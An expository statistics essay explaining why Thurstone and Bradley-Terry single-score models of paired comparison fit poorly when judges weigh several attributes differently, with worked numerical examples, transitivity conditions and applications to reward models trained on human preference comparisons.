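# Why single-score models of pairwise comparison can fit poorly when preferences depend on several attributes

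## How single-score models work and what they rule out

Paired comparison measures preference or perception by giving people two things at a time, called items, and asking which one they prefer, or which is heavier, brighter or better written. Researchers have used it to compare handwriting specimens, soft drinks, lotteries, sounds and scientific journals, and developers of language models now use it to compare their systems' answers. People find it easier to choose between two items than to rank a long list. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that a direct choice can also separate items that the same person would put in one category of a like/dislike scale.

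Most analyses of pairwise comparisons use single-score models, which give each item one number, its score, and treat the probability of choosing one item over another as an increasing function of the difference between their scores. The best known are Thurstone's model, from 1927, and the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. But items usually differ in several respects, or attributes, that matter to the person judging, as when one answer is more accurate and another is clearer. A single score can represent several attributes only if they combine into one quantity that governs every comparison. Whether people choose as if this were so is an empirical question, and the models make predictions definite enough for data to contradict.

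Models of pairwise comparison start from the proportion of times A is chosen over B. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon distinguish two interpretations of this proportion. Economists who study demand usually treat it as the share of a population that prefers A, while psychologists and experimental economists often treat it as the probability that one person picks A on a given occasion. The same formulas apply to both. In a study that Cattelan uses as a running example, 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six European business schools, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 had no preference. Splitting those 26 evenly gives London a share of 65.7%. This figure describes the population, and it would be the same whether each student had a firm opinion or all of them were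 wavering.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

A person who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens many times does not always give the same answer. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that an item makes a slightly different impression on each occasion. The impressions of one item form a normal distribution whose mean is the item's score S and whose standard deviation σ measures how much the impression fluctuates. On each occasion the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression.

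The rest is ordinary statistics. The difference between two normal impressions is itself normal, with mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two impressions within a single judgment. The law in its complete form is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations of a normal curve: 0 for a proportion of 50%, about 0.25 for 60%, about 0.84 for 80%. Dividing by the square root and applying the normal curve gives the probability that item 1 wins.

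Under the full law, a score difference does not determine a choice probability by itself, because some pairs may be much easier to tell apart than others. Suppose that two items lie one unit apart and that each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions are uncorrelated, the square root equals 1.41 and the better item wins 76% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, the square root falls to 0.45 and the better item wins almost 99% of the time.

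Nobody can estimate the full law from comparisons alone. It gives every pair its own correlation, so each observed proportion adds an unknown, and there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone showed that assuming a single correlation for all pairs would make the problem solvable with five or more items, since five items give ten proportions and only nine unknowns. Even that required heavy arithmetic in 1927, so he set out a series of simplifications.

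One of Thurstone's simplifying assumptions sets the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two specimens to zero. He thought that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which raises the correlation, while contrast between the specimens lowers it. He considered zero a safe assumption for a homogeneous series without distracting attributes. He also considered it safe for complex specimens such as children's drawings, because he thought contrast was weak there, but he presented this as a conjecture that needed an experiment.

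The last and simplest version, Case V, adds the assumption that all items have equally variable impressions. The square root becomes σ√2 for every pair, and with σ as the unit of measurement the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

This is a single-score model because the divisor is now a constant that only sets the units, so the score difference alone determines the probability. A correlation that was the same for every pair would also leave the divisor constant. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling, and wrote that its assumption of equal variability "should not be made without experimental test". But when statisticians now refer to the Thurstone model without qualification, they usually mean a normal curve applied to a plain difference of scores, which is how Cattelan defines it.

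Thurstone also warned about applying his law to groups. He treated the normal distribution as part of the scale's definition for a single judge, but for a group of judges who each see a pair once, it is an assumption that could be wrong. He considered it safe unless the judges split into camps, some biased towards certain features of a specimen and others against them, as people who care about different attributes do.

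### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item i has a positive worth πᵢ, and

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times in four. To get from worths to scores, write each worth as an exponential, π = eˢ, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the worth of A:

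P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) = logistic(s_A − s_B)

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. Solving for the difference gives the most useful property of the model:

s_A − s_B = ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal the score difference.

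The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Analysts fix one by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. Cattelan sets Stockholm, the least popular of the six schools, to zero and obtains 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris from a Thurstone model. Two judges can make identical comparisons even if one likes every item and the other likes none, so the scores don't show whether a judge likes an item.

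Bradley-Terry and Case V differ in their link function, the S-shaped curve that converts a score difference into a probability. The curve is logistic in Bradley-Terry and normal in Case V. Hamilton and colleagues note that these curves are so close in shape that the fitted models are usually very similar. Switching between the models is therefore unlikely to fix an analysis that has gone badly wrong.

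### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers also usually use Bradley-Terry to train language models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Bradley-Terry version is the most common kind of reward model.

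A table of chess players can list a score for each player, but there are too many possible responses for that, so the network computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response. This also lets it score text that nobody has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a special case of Bradley-Terry in which an item's score depends entirely on its features. The network still gives each response only one number. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists what that number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with whatever the annotators brought with them. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, but almost all developers reduce the record to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

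Training then follows the standard recipe of maximum likelihood. The model assigns a probability to each choice that an annotator made, and the developer looks for the network settings that make the whole set of choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln logistic(s_chosen − s_rejected)

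If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two units higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two units lower.

It helps to see where this loss comes to rest when annotators disagree. Suppose that 60% of them prefer response A to response B, and let d be the score difference. The average loss is

−0.6 · ln logistic(d) − 0.4 · ln logistic(−d)

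and its derivative with respect to d is logistic(d) − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest where logistic(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. For a single pair the best score difference is exactly the log-odds of the human choice, and a sufficiently flexible network can reach it. With a third response there are three pairs to satisfy, and the three differences are no longer free.

### What two comparisons imply about the remaining pair

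Suppose 60% of people choose A over B and 80% choose B over C. In the Bradley-Terry model, these two rates fix the share who would choose A over C at about 86%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

The odds for A over B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds for B over C are 80 to 20, or 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds are ratios of worths, and π_A/π_B times π_B/π_C equals π_A/π_C. The odds for A over C must therefore be 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 85.7%. Equivalently, the log-odds add, giving 0.405 + 1.386 = 1.792. Case V adds z-scores from the normal curve instead, giving 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095, a probability of 86.3%.

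Among the Vienna students, with ties split evenly, 65.7% chose London over Paris and 71.9% chose Paris over Stockholm. From these two figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that 83.1% would choose London over Stockholm, which is close to the actual 85.6%.

One can state the same rule for a closed loop. Go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and add up the log-odds of each step. Under Bradley-Terry this cycle sum is always zero, since every score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example it is 0.405 + 1.386 − 1.792 = 0. For London, Paris and Stockholm it is −0.20, with a standard error of roughly 0.24 if one treats the three proportions as independent, so these data give no reason to reject the model on this loop. (Independence is only an approximation, because the same students made all three comparisons.)

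Conversely, suppose every cycle sum in a complete set of comparisons is zero. If we choose any item R as a reference, we can define every other item's score as its log-odds against R. Because the loop through A, B and R sums to zero, the log-odds of A over B equal A's score minus B's score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model therefore requires only that every cycle sum is zero and that no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

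A single-score model places many restrictions on the choice probabilities. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 free scores, and the difference is the number of independent restrictions. Six business schools give 15 pairs, five free scores and ten restrictions, while ten items give 36 restrictions. A reward model faces such restrictions only where at least three responses to the same prompt are compared with one another, because a single pair per prompt cannot form a cycle. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, had several comparisons per prompt, and describes Bradley-Terry as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

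People can choose in circles even when the cycle sum is zero. If someone's choices are independent and follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with a 60% chance of picking A over B, 80% for B over C and 85.7% for A over C, the chance of picking A over B, B over C and then C over A is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.143, or 6.9%. The chance of the opposite circle, A over C, C over B and B over A, is also 6.9% (0.857 × 0.2 × 0.4). About one set of three choices in seven will therefore be circular by chance alone. Hamilton and colleagues trace several equivalent forms of the rule, one of which is that circles must be equally likely in both directions. A steady lean towards one direction is therefore evidence against the model, but a single circular set of answers is not.

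The logistic curve reaches 100% only at an infinite score difference, so no finite scores can represent a choice that always goes the same way. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, gave an example of the problem this causes. A person will always take six cents over five cents, and a large sum over nothing. Equal probabilities imply equal score differences, so one extra cent would have to be worth as much as the large sum. They called this conclusion intuitively absurd and excluded such pairs from their theory. A choice can be easy because one option is worth much more or because the two are simple to compare, but a score difference can represent only how much more one option is worth.

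### Strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity

The exact figure of 85.7% depends on the logistic curve, which is chosen for convenience. Another curve might fit, but part of the prediction is the same whatever curve is used.

Let F be any increasing link function with F(0) = 50%. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The score difference between A and C is the sum of these two nonnegative differences, so it is at least as large as either one. Because F is increasing, the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of the other two probabilities. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

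Two weaker conditions start from the same premise. Moderate stochastic transitivity replaces the larger of the two rates with the smaller, so A must beat C at least 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. He and Natenzon, who use the same two rates in their example, prove that moderate transitivity holds exactly when choices can be modeled by score differences, each divided by a measure of how different the two items are.

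Everything now depends on how often A beats C. Leaving exact ties aside, the possibilities are these.

| Share choosing A over C | What can still fit the three proportions |
|---|---|
| 85.7% | Bradley-Terry |
| 86.3% | Thurstone Case V |
| Any other share above 80% | A single-score model with a different link function |
| Between 60% and 80% | No single-score model; moderate transitivity holds |
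| Between 50% and 60% | No single-score model; only weak transitivity holds, and the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority |
| Below 50% | No ranking that agrees with every majority |

Definitions of the strong condition differ slightly over whether A's rate against C may equal the larger of the other two rates. If the link function is strictly increasing, A must beat C more than 80% of the time when the other two rates are 60% and 80%. The definition in He and Natenzon includes this stricter requirement, while Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives the stricter version a separate name. No finite set of data could distinguish a rate of exactly 80% from one very slightly above it, so the distinction matters for proofs but hardly at all for experiments.

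The transitivity conditions differ greatly in how much they exclude. If three items are numbered so that each beats those with higher numbers more than half the time, the three probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways. Weak transitivity permits all six orders, moderate transitivity permits four, and strong transitivity permits only the two in which the probability that item 1 beats item 3 is the largest. The gap between weak and moderate transitivity widens quickly as items are added. With five items, He and Natenzon calculate that fewer than one in seventeen of the orders permitted by weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity.

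The restriction comes from giving each item a single score, not from subtracting one score from another. Ryan describes a theorem that Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969. Suppose the probability of choosing A over B can be any function of their two scores that rises strictly with A's score and falls strictly with B's. For a finite set of items, such a function exists exactly when the choices satisfy the strict form of strong transitivity.

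### Three ways for a model to fail

Poor fit can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Suppose first that A beats C 82% of the time. Bradley-Terry and Case V are then wrong only about the shape of the curve, and changing the link function can repair the fit. A link function that flattens out sooner will match all three win rates, and Davidson and Marschak showed that a matching function always exists for three items if strong transitivity holds. The spacing between the scores changes, but their order stays the same.

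Strong transitivity is necessary for a difference model, but with more than three items it is not sufficient. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60%, C beats D 60%, A beats C 75%, B beats D 80% and A beats D 90%. Every set of three items satisfies strong transitivity. In a difference model, the score gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D, because 70% exceeds 60%. Adding the gap between B and C to both makes the gap between A and C larger than the gap between B and D. A should then beat C more often than B beats D, but the rates are 75% and 80%. No link function can make a difference model fit these rates, although a looser model of the kind that Tversky and Russo studied can still describe the choices with one score per item. The rates violate what Davidson and Marschak called the quadruple condition. Davidson and Marschak noted that even meeting this condition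 does not guarantee a difference model for every finite set.

Now let A beat C only 70% of the time. Majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority and the preferences contain no cycle. Yet no single-score model fits. A's score would have to be above B's and B's above C's, so the difference between A and C would be larger than the difference between B and C. But A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so the link function would have to fall as the difference grows. The cycle sum is 0.405 + 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.94, well away from zero. Estimation software will still return scores for such data, but they will be a compromise among proportions that no set of scores can jointly match.

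This middle case, in which weak transitivity holds but strong transitivity fails, is the easiest to overlook because it produces no cycles. An analyst who looks only for cycles may conclude that a single scale is adequate. Fang and colleagues describe strong transitivity as a crucial property of single-score models and report that its general validity has been questioned. They cite Zhang and Chen (2025), who argued that it may not hold in some applications and built an alternative model based on weak transitivity.

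Observed proportions can also violate strong transitivity by chance. In the Vienna data, again with ties split, St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 51.7% and Barcelona beat Stockholm with 63.5%, but St. Gallen beat Stockholm with only 59.4%. Strong transitivity requires at least 63.5% for that last pair. The shortfall is about a dozen students out of 303, or roughly one standard error, and the majority for St. Gallen over Barcelona could also be due to chance. Convincing evidence of a violation would require many more judgments or the same pattern across many sets of items.

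The most severe failure is a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Such a cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, and no ranking can agree with all three majorities. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called weak stochastic transitivity the most general probabilistic version of transitivity and held that inconsistency alone cannot explain its violation. Random variation around a fixed order can move proportions towards 50%, but it should not move them past it.

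That argument applies to one person with one underlying order. When the proportions come from a population, majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. He and Natenzon recall the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. If a third of the people rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) extended the point to individuals. They reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone's preferences were intransitive, because the order a person follows may vary from one occasion to the next.

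## A worked example with two attributes

A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings in a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. When a parent asks the child to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

He and Natenzon trace the history of this story. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes attributed it to L. J. Savage in 1965, and Tversky retold it in 1972 with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the trip to Paris with a small cash bonus. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had published the underlying argument in 1958, using bundles of goods. In each version, the person is evenly split between the first two options and always prefers the improved option to the original. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the child to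 choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, even though the bell has almost nothing to do with whether the child prefers a bicycle or a pony.

In the story, the bicycle with the bell dominates the plain one, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The bicycle and the pony form a trade-off pair, in which each item is better in some respect. Georgescu-Roegen made it an axiom that a consumer always picks a dominating bundle, however small its advantage. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) explains his reason, which was that people can measure the quantities in such a choice and so need not rely on their senses. A kitchen scale can show which of two bags holds more rice, but it can't show how much more rice would make up for a smaller bag of coffee.

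Another of Georgescu-Roegen's axioms gives an improved bundle a higher chance of being chosen over any third option, unless the outcome is already certain. But he rejected any direct jump from weak preference to certain choice, and his model is consistent with the idea that distant bundles are harder to compare than similar ones. The child may therefore lean slightly towards the bicycle once it has a bell.

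### Three responses and a varying weight

The story becomes easier to check with numbers. Suppose that annotators compare three responses to the same prompt, and that only accuracy and clarity matter to them. On scales from 0 to 10, the responses have these marks:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 |

A+ is the bicycle with the bell. It dominates A, while B forms a trade-off pair with each of the other two.

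In every judgment the annotator gives accuracy a weight w and clarity the remaining weight, 1 − w. The value of a response is its weighted average mark, so that

value of A = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

value of A+ = 8.5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6.5w

value of B = 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

The weight varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. (It falls outside 0 to 1 less than once in a million judgments.) Annotators also make slips, so each comparison adds normal noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, to the difference between the two values. The annotator chooses the response that has the higher value after the noise is added. The slips are needed for a fair test because Bradley-Terry cannot represent a choice that always goes the same way, and without slips A+ would practically always beat A.

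At the average weight of 0.5, A and B are both worth 5 and A+ is worth 5.25. On average, then, A+ is better than both A and B by 0.25.

When A+ is compared with A, the difference in value is 0.5w plus noise, with a mean of 0.25. The varying weight contributes 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025 to the variance and the noise contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.112. The mean is therefore 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution A+ wins 98.7% of the time.

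For A+ against B, the difference is 12.5w − 6 plus noise. Its mean is again 0.25, since 12.5 × 0.5 − 6 = 0.25. But variation in w now adds 12.5² × 0.1² = 1.5625 to the variance, which brings the total to 1.5725 and the standard deviation to 1.254. The mean is 0.20 standard deviations above zero, so A+ wins 57.9% of the time.

The difference between A and B is 12w − 6 plus noise, which has a mean of zero. Each wins half the time.

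The weight on accuracy, w, hardly affects the choice between A+ and A, because any annotator who gives accuracy some weight prefers A+, but it almost entirely determines the choice between A+ and B. Ignoring slips, annotators prefer A to B when w is above 0.50, and A+ to B when w is above 0.48. The extra half point of accuracy therefore changes the choice against B only when w is between 0.48 and 0.50, which happens in about 8% of judgments. This is why A+ beats B only 7.9 percentage points more often than A does.

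Thurstone's full law can describe these choices because it allows each pair to have its own correlation. If each response contributes half the noise, the impressions that A and A+ make on a judge have a correlation of about 0.99, while those of A and B have a correlation of about −0.99. These values don't fit Case V, which assumes the same correlation for every pair.

If the weight never changed, a single score could describe all three comparisons, even with two attributes. With w fixed at 0.5, A+ would beat both A and B 99.4% of the time, and A and B would still tie. But if the weight has a standard deviation of just 0.01, a single score no longer fits exactly, because A+ still beats A 99.4% of the time but beats B only 94.1% of the time.

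### Checking the rates against the transitivity conditions

In the original example, A+ beats A 98.7% of the time and A is level with B, so strong transitivity requires A+ to beat B at least 98.7% of the time. It fails because A+ beats B only 57.9% of the time. Moderate transitivity holds because it requires only that A+ beat B more than half the time. The preferences contain no cycle, and ranking A+ first, with A and B tied, fits all three results.

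Changing the link function would not help. The tie gives A and B the same score, so A+ must beat both equally often. A single-score model could fit 98.7% for both pairs or 57.9% for both, but not one of each.

Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds around any cycle to sum to zero. Here they are 4.36 for A+ over A, 0 for A over B, and −0.32 for B over A+, which sum to 4.04. To bring the sum to zero by changing only the tied pair, B would have to beat A by odds of 57 to 1.

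### Fitting Bradley-Terry to all three pairs

Suppose an analyst collects equally many comparisons of each pair, enough to make sampling error negligible, and fits Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that each response's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins. With one comparison per pair, A+ wins 1.57 of its two comparisons on average, B wins 0.92 and A wins 0.51.

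With B's score set to zero, the scores that match these totals are 1.00 for A+ and −0.63 for A. The model therefore predicts that A+ beats A 84% of the time (the logistic of 1.63) and that A+ beats B 73% of the time. It also predicts that B beats A 65% of the time, although A and B are tied.

All three predictions are wrong by the same 15.2 percentage points because of the condition on the totals. If the model predicts too few wins for A+ over A, it must predict equally many extra wins for A+ over B, and then equally many extra wins for B over A to offset B's extra losses. More data will not shrink these errors. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error for the tied pair would be only about 1.6 points, so comparing predicted and observed rates would make the misfit obvious.

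The model scores B above A, although annotators choose each equally often when comparing the two. A loses almost every comparison with its own improved version, while B loses to that version only slightly more often than it wins. The model can account for A's heavy losses only by lowering A's score, which also lowers A's predicted chance of being chosen over B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, with other numbers, such distortions can reverse a ranking even when the majority chose correctly in every pair.

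### Leaving out one pair

Suppose next that nobody compares A with B. This could easily happen, for example, if a developer tests a new version of a system against both the old version and a competitor without retesting the old version against the competitor.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, up to constants, the Bradley-Terry loss is a weighted average over pairs of how far the predicted probability is from the true one, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. A pair missing from the data has zero weight, so the model's prediction for it can be very wrong without increasing the loss.

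Bradley-Terry also fits the two remaining pairs exactly. Xing proves that the log-odds need to sum to zero only around loops of pairs that people have compared. Without the comparison between A and B, no loop remains, so the model can match any two proportions strictly between 0 and 1. The score of A+ must exceed B's by 0.32 and A's by 4.36. Setting B's score to zero gives 0.32 for A+ and −4.04 for A. The model then predicts that B beats A 98% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

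The table shows this fit, the one above, and the fits that leave out either of the other pairs. B's score is zero in every fit.

| Pairs in the data | Score of A+ | Score of A | A+ over A | A+ over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | | | 98.7% | 57.9% | 50% |
| All three pairs, equally often | 1.00 | −0.63 | 83.6% | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| Without A against B | 0.32 | −4.04 | 98.7% | 57.9% | 98.3% |
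| Without A+ against B | 4.36 | 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Without A+ against A | 0.32 | 0 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 50% |

Whichever pair is missing, the model fits the other two perfectly, and its prediction for the missing pair is off by the entire cycle sum of 4.04. The lead of A+ over B is 0.32 in two of the fits, 1.00 in another and 4.36 in the last, even though the annotators and responses are the same in all four. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that a single score is adequate, because the inconsistency can be detected only when the compared pairs form a loop.

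### Why one number cannot hold both facts

People almost always choose A+ over A, but they choose A+ over B only slightly more than half the time. A single-score model can fit a near-certain choice only by putting the two items far apart, and a near-even choice only by putting them close together. It must therefore place A far below A+ and B just below A+. This puts A far below B, even though people choose A and B equally often.

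The contradiction comes from treating the choice rate as a measure of how much better one response is. A+ is better than A and better than B by the same average amount, but the choice rates differ because its advantage over A is small and consistent, while its advantage over B is an average of large differences in both directions. In a typical judgment, the annotator sees a difference of about one point between A and B, nearly four times the difference between A+ and A. That difference favors A half the time and B the other half, so the strong preferences cancel out, and the single-score model treats A and B as equally good in every judgment.

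Xing warns of a similar mistake that arises when annotators have limited attention. An even split may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way the annotators fail to notice. Bradley-Terry assigns a small score difference in both cases.

### The same pattern in real choices

Experiments have produced rates much like those of the bicycles and the pony. In a study by Tversky and Russo (1969), described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had different shapes but equal areas, and the inmates chose each half the time. A third rectangle was larger than both by the same small amount, so it was the correct answer in either comparison. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape.

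Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) found a gap of about the same size with lotteries. For each of 21 Caltech undergraduates, they adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until the student chose each about half the time. Students chose a third lottery, which dominated the low-risk one, 95% of the time against the low-risk lottery but only 78% of the time against the high-risk one. Because the lotteries were matched to each student, the even split did not come from mixing students who always preferred high risk with others who always preferred low risk.

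In other data, mixing people with different tastes could be the whole explanation. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment on snack foods in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These rates satisfy moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity, which would require at least 84% for the last pair. The cycle sum is 1.53. But the same rates could arise even if everyone chose with complete consistency and found no comparison difficult. This would happen if 58% of people ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, and 39% ranked fruit snacks first (23% preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16% the reverse).

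But differing tastes cannot explain every set of rates. Take the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Any ranking without ties makes one or two of them true, so in a population of people with fixed rankings the three percentages must add up to between 100% and 200%. Lenfant lists the same bounds among the theorems Georgescu-Roegen derived from his axioms. The snack choices give 84 + 58 + 39 = 181%, and the three responses give 98.7 + 50 + 42.1 = 190.8%, so such a population could produce either set. Si gives a case that such a population could not produce, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. The sum is then 90 + 90 + 40 = 220%, so at least some individuals must find A and C harder to compare than their difference in value would suggest.

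## People and moments that weight the attributes differently

The annotators in the worked example agreed that accuracy and clarity are both good. They differed only in how much weight they gave each attribute when they made each choice, which was enough to break strong transitivity. These violations can occur with any number of attributes, and a general formula shows which pairs of items cause them.

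### Normally distributed weights

Let each item have a mark on each of K attributes, and let a judge value an item by multiplying each mark by a weight and adding up the results. When the judge compares A with B, only the differences between their marks matter. If d₁ is A's mark on the first attribute minus B's, and so on, A's lead in value is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Suppose that the weights vary between judges, or between one judge's decisions, and follow a joint normal distribution. The weight on attribute k has mean m_k, and ω_kl is its covariance with the weight on attribute l. Slips add independent normal noise with variance s² to each comparison. A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, so A's lead is normal with

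mean M = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + m_K d_K

variance V = s² + the sum of ω_kl d_k d_l over all k and l

A wins whenever its lead is positive, and therefore

P(A over B) = Φ(M / √V)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

M is a difference of scores, A's average value minus B's, but a single-score model leaves out the denominator. If every difference in marks doubles, M doubles, but so does the part of the standard deviation that comes from the weights, so the win rate levels off as the items move further apart. If M equals that part of the standard deviation, the win rate approaches 84% and never exceeds it, whereas under Case V it would approach 100%.

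Even when weights vary, a single score with a suitable link function fits exactly if all the items lie along one line, for instance if every extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of clarity. The win rate then depends only on how far apart two items are along that line. Misfit arises when some pairs differ in a way that nearly everyone values, while other pairs trade one attribute for another.

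This formula is a case of Thurstone's full law. A judge who puts unusual weight on accuracy is more impressed by every accurate response, so the impressions of similar items are highly correlated and the difference between them is steady. Varying weights are therefore one reason why Thurstone's conjecture of zero correlation can fail. Calculating the variances and correlations from the marks shows that the expression under Thurstone's square root equals V. The fault lies in Case V, which replaces √V with a constant, rather than in the full law. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the full law under its modern name, the correlated probit model.

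With normal weights, however, moderate transitivity always holds. A's average lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, while the standard deviation for A and C is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. If both leads are positive, the ratio M/√V for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios. Data that clearly violate moderate transitivity, or contain a majority cycle, need another explanation, such as weights that fall into separate clusters.

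### Pooling groups that each follow Bradley-Terry

Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and the Bradley-Terry model describes each group perfectly. Both groups choose A over B three times in four, but they disagree about C.

| | Worths of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 27, 9, 1 | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| Group 2 | 3, 1, 9 | 75% | 10% | 25% |
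| Both together | | 75% | 50% | 60.7% |

In the pooled data, A beats B 75% of the time, and B and C each win half the time against each other, so strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time. A actually beats C 60.7% of the time, and no link function can make a single-score model fit these rates.

The problem arises because pooling the groups averages their probabilities rather than their log-odds. The log-odds of A over C are 3.30 in group 1 and −1.10 in group 2. Their average, 1.10, corresponds to the 75% that Bradley-Terry requires. Pooling instead averages 96.4% and 25%, and because the logistic curve flattens near 100%, group 1's strong preference counts for less than its log-odds would suggest. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry groups have no single Bradley-Terry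 equivalent. They note that applying the curve to the average score difference gives only an approximation, which is poor when the groups differ widely.

Some mixed populations do follow Bradley-Terry exactly. This happens, for example, when each person has a fixed ranking drawn as if by a lottery that picks the top item with probability proportional to its worth, then picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. People in such a population can disagree a great deal, yet as Shirali and colleagues point out, the share who prefer one item to another is exactly the Bradley-Terry share. Disagreement alone does not make the model fail, but related disagreements do, as when everyone who likes one accurate response also likes the others.

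### Three groups and a majority cycle

With three groups, pooling can even produce a majority cycle. Suppose that three responses have these marks:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A third of the judges go by accuracy and rank the responses X, Y, Z. Another third go by clarity and rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest go by brevity and rank them Z, X, Y. Two-to-one majorities therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This is the Condorcet paradox again, but here it arises only because judges attend to different attributes. The rankings stay the same even if judges consider all three attributes, as long as each group gives its favorite more than a third of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two.

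If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same score. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons against one response and one third against the other, so all three have the same total number of wins, and a maximum likelihood fit must reproduce those totals. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, but the true figure is 66.7% in one direction. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 × ln 2, or 2.08.

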